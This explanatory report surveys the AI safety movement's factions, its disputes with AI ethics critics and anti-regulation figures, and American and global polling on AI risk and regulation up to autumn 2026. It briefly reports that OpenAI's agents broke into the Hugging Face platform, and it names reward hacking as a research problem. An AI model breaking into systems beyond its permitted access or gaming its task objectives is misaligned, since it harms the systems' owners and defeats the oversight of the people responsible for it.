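# How the AI safety movement divides over regulation, and where public and elite opinion stand

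## The AI safety movement and the questions that divide it

The AI safety movement is a loose network of researchers, campaigners, funders and company staff who work to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They worry most about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Some fear that terrorists will use such systems to make bioweapons, others that a few people will use them to seize power, and many that humans will lose control of them and perhaps die out. They disagree, often bitterly, about what governments should do, and since 2023 they have taken that disagreement into American state legislatures, Congress and election campaigns.

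### Origins

Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* begins its history of the movement around 1995 with the Extropians, a mailing list of techno-optimists who hoped to hasten the day when machines surpass human intelligence. (Justen discloses that he works for a journalism centre funded by Coefficient Giving, one of the movement's main donors.) Those who posted there included a teenage Eliezer Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. In 1998 Yudkowsky still thought it a duty to reach that day as fast as possible. By 2001 he was trying to work out how to design an AI that would stay benevolent, but he never found an answer that satisfied him. He co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and a community of worried readers formed around his blog and its successor, the web forum LessWrong.

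Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the argument to the bestseller lists in 2014. It also helped to motivate the founding of OpenAI, according to *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an essay in Transformer, a news site that covers AI. More than once, people who feared the technology helped to build it. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel in 2010, and within weeks Thiel gave them their first large investment. In 2021 seven senior OpenAI employees who doubted their managers' commitment to safety left and founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals.

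Much of the movement's money came from effective altruism, a school of giving that began among Oxford philosophers and asks how to do the most good. Its donors first gave to relieve extreme poverty. As they came to count the interests of future generations, they gave higher priority to preventing human extinction. The foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was slow to follow, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky sharply criticized Yudkowsky's institute in 2012. The foundation made AI risk an official focus in 2016 and has since put more than $530 million into it, by Justen's count, mainly from the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

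Meanwhile, researchers turned the philosophers' fear into engineering problems. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, single out *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Its list included reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing the task, and scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise a system whose work they can no longer check.

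### The extinction statement of 2023

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 brought these issues to public attention. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had not signed it.

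On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit that does research and advocacy, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive. CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leader of Meta had signed.

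The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* remains the point of widest agreement in the movement. It was deliberately kept to one sentence. In the preamble, the organisers explained that they wanted to create common knowledge, so that each worried expert could see how many others were worried. The sentence contains no policy, probability estimate or date, so a person who wanted all AI development stopped could sign it alongside the chief executive of a frontier company.

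Politicians took up the subject within months. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public weighs such risks, mentions discussions in the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament that took place before the British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. When officials began to ask what they should do, the signatories gave different answers.

### Where members part

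The deepest disagreement is over whether to halt AI development or govern it. MIRI's staff want a halt. Aaron Scher, one of its researchers, told TVW, a public-affairs broadcaster, that if humanity builds superintelligence with current methods "it would go catastrophically wrong". If he is right, a law requiring companies to publish their safety plans achieves little, since nobody has an adequate plan. Members who prefer governance tend to think that engineers can learn to control AI step by step, on systems that are dangerous but still manageable, and that tests and audits give them time to do so. The disagreement rests on two questions of fact: whether methods that work on today's models will work on much stronger ones, and whether any government could enforce a halt.

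The two positions became harder to tell apart in September 2026, when Amodei, who had long asked for regulation, called for a global slowdown. OpenAI's agents had broken into the software platform Hugging Face that summer. The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* lists Altman and Elon Musk among those who agreed with Amodei.

Supporters of AI rules also have to decide who should enforce them. Courts and markets could do some of the enforcement. Liability, a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, gives companies a reason to be careful, and insurers or private auditors can make carelessness cost them money. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, have sponsored a bill that would class AI systems as products so that victims can sue. But courts act after the damage, and nobody would be left to sue after human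 extinction. Members of the movement who take that scenario most seriously therefore lean towards a national regulator that can stop a model before release, and those who expect other countries to carry on regardless want a treaty or an international body. A treaty would cover more of the danger than a court can, but it would need the consent of far more people, including officials in Beijing.

The movement's most personal dispute is over whether to work inside the AI companies or against them. According to Justen, the flashpoint is Anthropic, which people around Yudkowsky see as hypocritical and people around Open Philanthropy see as a cautious company that may avert disaster. Family ties complicate the argument, since Karnofsky is married to one of Anthropic's founders and now works there. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), an NPR guide to the factions, reports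 that the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

For most of its history, the movement also deliberately stayed small. Insiders feared that publicity would set off a race to build superintelligence, a fear Transformer concedes was reasonable given how Bostrom's book helped OpenAI. They also feared that voters' concerns about jobs or surveillance would push extinction off the agenda. Insularity was already among the main complaints of the 17 experts interviewed about the field's strategy for *Big Picture AI Safety (2024)*. When protesters gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026, Transformer estimated the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred.

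Advocates of a broad coalition, such as Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First, reply that people who worry about their jobs can worry about runaway machines as well. But the members of such a coalition want different policies, which makes it far easier for them to block a bill than to write one. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, both spoke in favour of tight restrictions on AI at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Sanders asked for an immediate pause and a treaty with China, while Bannon asked for a national regulator and for cutting China off from American AI.

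Many people belong to more than one of the strands in the table. Texas Public Radio draws the lines differently, separating "safetyists", who do research and campaign, from effective altruists, who fund the work. It puts Yudkowsky among the effective altruists, which is doubtful because, according to Justen's history, his circle and the effective altruist funders have argued with each other for years.

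| Strand | Organisations and people | Policy put first |
|---|---|---|
| Halt development | MIRI (Yudkowsky, Nate Soares); PauseAI, a protest group; Future of Life Institute (Max Tegmark) | A pause, or a ban on superintelligence, ideally by international agreement |
| Safety laws for developers | CAIS (Dan Hendrycks); AI Policy Institute, which publishes polls | Mandatory safety and security standards for frontier AI companies |
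| Liability and private audit | Gabriel Weil and Gillian Hadfield, legal scholars; Fathom, a non-profit | A duty to pay for harm; licensed private auditors |
| Research funding | Coefficient Giving; 80,000 Hours, a careers adviser | Money and trained people for technical and policy research |
| Work inside companies | Anthropic (Amodei); Google DeepMind (Hassabis) | Safety research at the frontier, backed by national regulation |
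| Popular coalition | Humans First (McCoy), with Sanders and Bannon as allies | Government limits on AI companies that also cover jobs, children and corporate power |

### The feud with AI ethics critics

Critics in the AI ethics field also want AI companies regulated, but because of harm AI already does: biased hiring software, mass surveillance, poor treatment of data workers, and the power a few technology companies have gathered. Timnit Gebru, one of the best known of these critics, left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the flaws of language models.

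Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, describe what AI "ethicists" and "doomers" hold against each other. The ethicists dismiss talk of extinction as shoddy thinking, or as a trick companies use to draw attention away from their own products. Many doomers treat present harms as trivial beside the catastrophe they expect. Politics widens the gap, because the ethicists' concerns about labour and race are associated with the left, while many doomers feel closer to libertarians or national security hawks. Meanwhile, Arnold and Toner argue, lobbyists who want no rules at all face little opposition.

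They propose policies that either camp could back for its own reasons: better-staffed regulators, a proper science of measuring AI systems, a public register of incidents, mandatory disclosure, and liability. They also propose third-party audits under a public overseer, like the one that supervises the auditors of American public companies. The list is persuasive, but agreeing on policies does not settle which risks should come first. A regulator with a small staff must still decide whether to test a model first for bias in hiring or for help with bioweapons.

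AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly ignore each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers from the two fields and used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. They classed 95.4 per cent as disengaged. Only 32 papers attacked the other side, and ethics papers were more likely to do so than safety papers. Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship in a sample of 6,442 conference papers and found that 83 per cent of the links between co-authors joined people in the same camp. However, they assigned camps by keyword, and half of the authors with two or more papers had used the vocabulary of both, so the camps may be less separate than they appear.

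The critics mainly argue that talk of extinction distracts from present harm. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, who read headlines about catastrophe, immediate harm or the benefits of AI. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about extinction, and the catastrophe headlines did not reduce that worry. This is good evidence about the public, but the critics are also concerned about distraction in the use of research money, talent and legislators' time, which an experiment with headlines cannot measure.

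### Opponents of regulation

Opponents of regulation reject both camps. In his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen lists both existential risk and tech ethics as enemies. His allies include David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, and Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia. They argue that the fears are overblown and that delay would lead to preventable deaths, reduce growth and let China take the lead.

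They also accuse safety advocates of serving big companies. Fortune (2023) reported that within about a week of the extinction statement, Andreessen warned of a "cartel of government-blessed A.I. vendors" protected from competition by start-ups. The charge has some force, given who signed the statement. But Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped Andreessen found a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections) to campaign against candidates who favour regulation, and he would have little reason to do so if regulation simply benefited the largest companies.

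Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is also sceptical that machines will take over. In a remark that TVW quotes, he calls centralised control of AI the biggest danger, because AI will come to filter what people read and hear. An ethics critic might share that fear.

### How to read a poll about AI

Nearly every group in this debate cites polls, which usually measure support (whether people say yes to a policy when asked) but seldom salience (how much the issue affects their votes). A voter can favour a pause in AI development and still choose a candidate based on the cost of living, and a politician who knows this can ignore a large majority with little risk of losing votes.

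Support varies with the wording of the question. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67 per cent of Americans favoured a pause in the summer of 2025. Verasight first told respondents that "some experts" had proposed the idea, and described the pause as temporary, lasting until stronger regulations were in place. It did not mention China or cost. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) made voters choose between policies, which gave them a real alternative, though the pollster still decided the options.

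People also tend to agree with whatever statement a questionnaire gives them, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models (2025)* cites an estimate of around 10 per cent for its size in humans. Asking a question both ways reduces the bias but may not remove it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds (2025)* measured support for slowing AI with three statements, each scored from 1 to 7. Two favoured slowing AI, and the third opposed it and was scored in reverse. Someone who strongly agrees with all three gets 7, 7 and 1, an average of 5, which is still above the neutral 4. The same person would average 7 on the survey's scale for banning advanced AI, because all three of its statements favour a ban.

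Leaders also shape people's answers. People rely most on elite cues, which are signals from politicians or other prominent figures about what to think, when an issue is complex and they know little about it, according to research summarised in *Who Gets to Come In? (2025)*, a study of opinion on immigration. AI fits that description. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence? (2025)*, which surveyed Germans and Americans, found more support for moderating AI systems' output among Green and Democratic voters. This matches what their parties' leaders argue, but those voters may have chosen their parties because they already thought that way.

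American politicians still give voters conflicting cues on AI. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes it as a rare issue on which politicians and voters have yet to make up their minds. In September 2026 a Republican voter could hear Trump refuse to slow AI down, Hawley demand answers from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, and John Thune, the Senate majority leader, promise a "light touch" with guardrails for the gravest threats. Voters have been answering pollsters without a settled party line to follow, and some will probably change their answers if their leaders adopt one.

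## What the public and AI experts tell pollsters

Pollsters questioned Americans about AI almost weekly in the autumn of 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and ahead of the midterm elections on 3 November. In poll after poll, majorities thought AI was developing too fast and that companies and government were doing too little about its dangers. But the share who fear human extinction ranges from about a quarter to about three-quarters, depending on the question.

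### The American polls of autumn 2026

In September AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with a research institute at the University of Chicago, asked adults about the speed of AI development. Sixty-four per cent thought it too fast and 8 per cent too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports for AP-NORC that eight in ten want the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

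More people think AI needs watching than think it is bad. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll completed on 20 September, 73 per cent of Americans worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, but only 39 per cent thought AI was having a negative impact on society, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Another 11 per cent called the impact positive, which leaves half the sample without a view.

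Three weeks later, ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos asked whether AI was good or bad for society. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 57 per cent said bad and 42 per cent said good. Almost nobody took a middle position, presumably because the pollsters did not offer one. If the two samples were alike, the undecided half of the Reuters/Ipsos sample would have split 31 to 18 in AI's favour when forced to choose.

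Americans worry more about people using AI to cause harm than about AI causing harm on its own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that even more worry about people using the models to harm others. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which made respondents choose, 52 per cent were more concerned about harm by humans and 33 per cent about harm by autonomous agents. In the ABC poll, 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computers, 65 per cent of many jobs disappearing, 54 per cent of greater inequality, and 33 per cent of extinction, the lowest figure for any danger listed. This ranking is closer to the priorities of those in the movement who worry about misuse than to MIRI's, and an AI ethics critic would have little reason to object to it.

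| Poll (2026) | Dates and sample | Question in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September; 2,051 adults | Do you worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people? | Most do |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September; 1,277 adults | Is AI's impact on society positive or negative? | 39% negative, 11% positive |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September; adults | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
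| AP-NORC | September; adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Reuters/Ipsos | October; voters | Could AI get out of control and put humankind's future at risk? | 62% yes |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October; 2,545 adults | How high is the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI? | 33% "high risk" |

### Fear of extinction, by wording

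The last two rows of the table can both be right, although they look contradictory. In the same month, Ipsos found that 62 per cent of voters thought AI could endanger humankind's future and that 33 per cent of adults saw a high risk of extinction.

The 62 per cent agreed that AI *could* endanger humankind, a statement someone can truthfully accept whether they put the chance of disaster at 2 per cent or 80 per cent. The 33 per cent rated the risk of extinction as high, whereas someone who puts it at 2 per cent would presumably choose a lower rating. Nearly everyone who sees a high risk should also accept the milder statement, so the 33 per cent should fall almost entirely within the 62 per cent. On that reading, a third of Americans think the danger high, a little under a third think it real but not high, and the rest reject it or are unsure.

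The two questions also describe different disasters. The Reuters/Ipsos question is broader, which pushes its 62 per cent up, because humankind's future would be at risk if machines took power for good or civilisation collapsed, even if some people survived. But it covers only AI that gets out of control, which pushes the figure down, while a person answering the ABC question could have in mind a terrorist who uses an obedient AI to design a virus. The order of the items and what else is on the list matter as well. ABC's respondents graded extinction along with hacking and job losses, which they read about in the news, and extinction may have seemed remote by comparison.

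The difference between voters and adults explains little of the gap. If two-thirds of adults were voters and 62 per cent of those voters thought the risk of extinction was high, they alone would make up 41 per cent of all adults, more than the 33 per cent in question.

Other pollsters have worded the question differently. Reuters and Ipsos first asked about it two months after the open letter of 2023, and Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) became a standard reference for campaigners. Axios' *Americans distrust AI giants* reported a poll that the AI Policy Institute commissioned in July 2023. In March 2026 YouGov asked about "a technology" that ends the human race, without naming AI. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a poll in which the magazine The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters how likely extinction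 was.

| Pollster and date | What people accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute/YouGov, July 2023 | AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race | About 75% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 | AI could get out of control and put humankind's future at risk | 62% |
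| Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | AI could threaten civilisation | 61% |
| YouGov, March 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | High risk of human extinction | 33% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |

Fewer people agree when a question asks them to commit to a stronger claim. All the questions that use "could", and only those, draw a majority. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73 per cent were concerned but only 38 per cent were "very" concerned, which is close to ABC's figure. A campaigner who cites 62 or 73 per cent is counting everyone who does not dismiss the idea. A better estimate of the share who expect extinction or think the risk is high is a quarter to a third, which is still tens of millions of adults.

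### What has changed since 2023

Most of the rise in concern about AI coincided with the arrival of ChatGPT. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports six years of answers to a Pew Research Center question on whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes respondents more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023. It was 52 per cent again in June 2026, although models had become far more capable in those three years.

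Overall concern stayed flat because rises in some age groups offset falls in others. Between 2023 and 2026 concern rose from 42 to 55 per cent among adults under 30 and fell from 59 to 47 per cent among people aged 50 to 64. The young used to be the least worried age group and are now among the most worried. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a similar change among adults under 30, with the share who believe that AI does more harm than good rising from 30 per cent in 2023 to 47 per cent in 2026. Among all adults that share dipped and then recovered, so it is up sharply since 2025 but no higher than in 2023.

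Fear of job losses has grown more steadily. Pew found that 71 per cent expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. Gallup's figure for the next ten years rose from 73 to 79 per cent in one year.

In Fox News polls, confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly fell from 39 to 36 per cent over three years, a change that could easily be sampling error. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this as a growing belief that Washington cannot do the job.

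| Measure | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew) | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% | Flat |
| The same, ages 18–29 (Pew) | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% | Up |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs in 20 years (Pew) | – | 64% | – | 71% | Up |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% | – | 31% | 39% | Down, then up |
| AI could threaten civilisation (2023) or humankind's future (2025, 2026) (Reuters/Ipsos) | 61% | – | 62% | 62% | Flat |
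| Confident that the federal government can regulate AI (Fox News) | 39% | – | – | 36% | Flat |

Fear for humankind's future is the most surprising of the measures that stayed flat. Reuters and Ipsos found that about 62 per cent of respondents held this fear in both August 2025 and October 2026, despite the Hugging Face attack and the company heads' calls for a slowdown in between. Perhaps people who find the idea plausible had made up their minds by 2023. Quinnipiac also found little change between March and September 2026 in the share who expect AI to do them more harm than good.

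Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that AI entered the top ten for the first time in Chapman University's annual survey of Americans' fears. AI's harm to the political process ranked third and its harm to the economy seventh, both ahead of climate change. Corrupt officials ranked first, as they do every year, so Americans who want the state to control AI may also fear that its officials are corrupt.

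Some apparent trends are artefacts. YouGov (2026) found on 9–11 May that 71 per cent thought AI development was moving too fast. Three weeks later YouGov (2026) asked a similar question and found 65 per cent. The first poll's answers add up to 100 per cent and the second's to 88, so about 12 per cent in the second poll must have said they were not sure or skipped the question. Among those who gave an opinion, 74 per cent said "too quickly", so the lower figure does not show that concern had eased. Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable data on attitudes to AI is rare, which leaves commentators to compare polls that differ in such details.

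### The gap between the parties

In 2023 Republican voters seemed more worried about AI than Democratic voters. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that May, 70 per cent of people who had voted for Trump in 2020 were concerned about AI harming humanity, compared with 60 per cent of Biden voters, according to Tech Newsday's *Over two-thirds of Americans wary of AI threats*.

By the autumn of 2026 the order had reversed, and Democrats were more worried about AI than Republicans. AP-NORC found that 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In the ABC poll, 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans call AI's risks very serious.

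Trump is the obvious explanation for the partisan gap. He has called warnings about AI a "hoax", which gives his voters reason to dismiss them and Democrats reason to take them seriously. The timing also fits, since the parties differed by 9 and 5 points on the pace of AI in YouGov's May and June polls and by 22 points in AP-NORC's September poll. But the two pollsters use different panels, and CBS News, which also uses YouGov, wrote in mid-September that views did not closely follow partisanship.

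In the ABC poll, 54 per cent of Republicans and 80 per cent of Democrats said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI. Among Republicans who identify with Trump's MAGA movement, 80 per cent approve of his handling of the issue, compared with 49 per cent of other Republicans. A Republican senator who backs a safety law therefore opposes the president, but not most Republican voters.

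### Whom people trust to oversee AI

Most American voters want AI regulated, but they disagree about who should do it. In December 2025 Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters who should oversee the technology. Of these, 28 per cent chose the tech industry, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president. About one in ten wanted no regulation.

The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked adults in early 2026 whether the federal government or the states should take the lead. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a very different result from Fox's, with 52 per cent choosing the federal government, 15 per cent the states and a third not sure. Annenberg offered two options and Fox five, and Fox split the federal government into Congress and the president, which together drew 35 per cent. Supporters of a single national law can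 cite Annenberg, while defenders of state laws can cite Fox. Neither pollster told respondents what the states or Congress had done, and the large "not sure" group suggests that many had never considered the question.

The industry's 28 per cent is close to the results of two other polls, and about a quarter of the public seems to trust the industry. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 24 per cent had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 74 per cent had little or none. Gallup found that 27 per cent trust businesses to use AI responsibly.

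The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked 2,000 adults who should decide how advanced AI develops. International scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations took the first three places, and AI companies came fourth. Fox's poll did not include a scientific body as an option, and some of its respondents may have picked the industry because it at least understands the technology.

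Neither party has won the public's trust on AI. In the ABC poll 26 per cent trusted the Democrats more, 19 per cent the Republicans more, and 49 per cent neither. In April the two parties had been about level. A smaller share, about 40 per cent, trusted neither in the AP-NORC poll, but that poll also let people say they trusted both equally, and nearly 20 per cent did. Only about half of the parties' own supporters told AP-NORC that their party was better equipped to handle AI.

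Most people thus want the government to regulate AI more, but expect it to do so badly. Fox News found in January 2026 that 63 per cent of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Both opponents of regulation and people who want independent auditors instead of a federal agency can cite that result.

### AI researchers and officials

AI experts are far more hopeful about AI than the public is. In 2024 the Pew Research Center put the same questions to 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts identified from AI conference programmes, and it published the results in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Of the experts, 56 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. AI would lead to fewer jobs according to 39 per cent of the experts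 and 64 per cent of the public.

The two groups nearly agreed on regulation. Among the experts, 56 per cent said they worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far, as did 58 per cent of the public. This contradicts the common claim that only ignorant people want AI regulated, at least for experts who answer surveys. Most of these experts did not oppose regulation, although people who build AI for a living may well overrate its benefits, which should bias them against regulating it.

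AI researchers can be hopeful and still take extinction seriously. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts, a research group that is part of the safety movement, ran the survey. About two-thirds of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, but between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

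That range comes from a wording experiment inside the survey. Some researchers, chosen at random, gave the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median answer was 5 per cent. Others gave the probability that humans would *fail to control* advanced AI, with the same outcome, and their median was 10 per cent. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so the second probability cannot logically be larger than the first. Describing a mechanism evidently made the disaster easier to imagine. Since an added clause can double specialists' median estimate, the public's answers shouldn't be read as careful forecasts.

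Only about 15 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to reply. The group published another round in September 2026, but participants had answered in December 2024, before most of the events that now dominate the debate. Individual researchers have since expressed greater concern. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, according to The Straits Times.

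Surveys of officials are rarer, and the best-known study covers local government. *Local US Officials' Views on the Impacts and Governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of local policymakers conducted in 2022 and again in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. A majority supported government oversight of AI, Democrats more consistently than Republicans, who moved to majority support between the two rounds. Many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. However, these officials do not write laws for frontier developers, and both rounds took place before Trump and the super PACs entered the debate over AI regulation.

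### Outside the United States

Americans are among the most worried about AI of the 25 publics surveyed by the Pew Research Center. Its *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found that 50 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, the same share as in Italy. The median across countries was 34 per cent, and South Korea's share was 16 per cent. Pew also asked whom people trusted to regulate AI effectively. A median of 53 per cent trusted the European Union, compared with 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China.

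Axios reported in 2023 that 62 per cent of British adults wanted laws and regulations on the use of AI. It also cited a survey by the accounting firm KPMG, in which 71 per cent of people across 17 countries thought regulation necessary.

People in China seem more hopeful about AI and more trusting of their government to regulate it. KPMG found that 86 per cent of people in China were confident in the government's ability to regulate AI, compared with 49 per cent in the United States and 45 per cent in Britain. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, drawing on Ipsos surveys, reported that 83 per cent of people in China saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products, compared with 39 per cent in the United States.

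The Chinese figures deserve less weight than the American ones. People in an authoritarian state have a reason to tell pollsters that they trust the government, and Ipsos warns that its online samples in China are more urban, educated and affluent than the population. Respondents' optimism about AI products is probably real, since criticising a chatbot carries little risk. But it doesn't show whether they fear superintelligence, and Chinese officials' views on that matter more than the public's.

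Global surveys are also mostly about everyday products. In its *AI Monitor*, Ipsos (2026) found that 54 per cent of people across the countries it covers think AI products have profoundly changed their daily lives in the past few years, and 66 per cent expect them to do so in the next few. Respondents could agree with both statements without having heard of a frontier safety law.

### How far to trust the answers

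Many of the polls that campaigners cite come from organisations with a stake in the results. The AI Policy Institute favours caution, and the Future of Life Institute wants a halt. Companies also commission polls. Ipsos (2026) surveyed roughly 21,000 people in 21 countries for Google. A reputable firm usually collects the answers, so there is little reason to suspect fabrication, but the client helps choose the questions.

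The advocates' polls get similar results to neutral polls on questions that both have asked. The AI Policy Institute found in 2023 that 82 per cent of voters did not trust tech executives to regulate AI, and a Quinnipiac poll found that 74 per cent of respondents had little or no trust in AI leaders. Results are more likely to mislead where only the advocates have asked, because their polls tend to describe a policy in its most attractive form and rarely present the opponents' best argument before asking respondents for their view.

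Acquiescence bias can inflate agreement with a single statement such as "AI could threaten civilisation", but it cannot easily inflate Pew's 52 per cent, because Pew asked respondents to choose between three descriptions of their feelings, not to agree with a statement. People may also agree with opposite statements because they believe both. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that Americans see both risks and benefits in AI. In Annenberg's results, 57 per cent expected AI to help medical research and 69 per cent expected it to harm privacy.

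A more damaging objection is that many people have no real opinion and make one up when the pollster calls. Annenberg tested this by interviewing 1,241 people twice, about four months apart, and correlating their two sets of answers. A correlation of 1 would mean that everybody kept their place relative to the others, and 0 that the first answer did not help predict the second. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country and 0.66 for how often people had used AI in the past month, which is a matter of fact. Opinions about AI's impact were therefore about as steady as people's reports of their own behaviour. However, the 0.64 figure leaves out roughly 150 people with the weakest views, mostly those who were unsure in one or both rounds.

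Voters can hold a steady opinion about AI without treating it as a priority. In The Argument's poll, 27 per cent of voters thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent listed AI among their two most important issues. Jain calculates that 25 per cent of voters held the first view without ranking the issue, which leaves about 2 per cent who did both. Roughly two in three of the voters who ranked AI therefore do not expect extinction and must have other reasons for ranking it.

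Experiments are the best way to find out how easily opinions change, because researchers randomly assign the messages people hear. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about catastrophe did not reduce people's worry about immediate harms, so at least some attitudes don't change after a single message. Arguments about policy seem to have more effect. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* tested two replies to the case for building more data centres. A promise to protect consumers and the environment had net support of 44 points, while a call to slow or stop construction had 4. But the replies differed in both policy and tone, so the test cannot separate the effects of each.

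Nobody has yet measured how these opinions would hold up under long, well-funded campaigns on both sides. Jain thinks they could shift quickly once people feel the effects of AI in their own lives, and compares the issue to abortion. Before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, polls did little to predict how much the decision would hurt Republicans in 2022.

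## Calls to pause AI or ban superintelligence

Since 2023, people who want AI development halted have made three main public demands: first a six-month pause, then a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, and then a bill in Congress that combines a pause with a permanent ban. The demands have become more ambitious, while most Americans still tell pollsters they want to slow AI down, not stop it.

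### The open letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. During the pause, the labs and outside experts would write shared, independently audited safety protocols to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also urged governments to set up, among other things, an AI regulator, a way to track large stocks of computing power, liability for harm, and public funding for safety research. Its 31,810 signatories include Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

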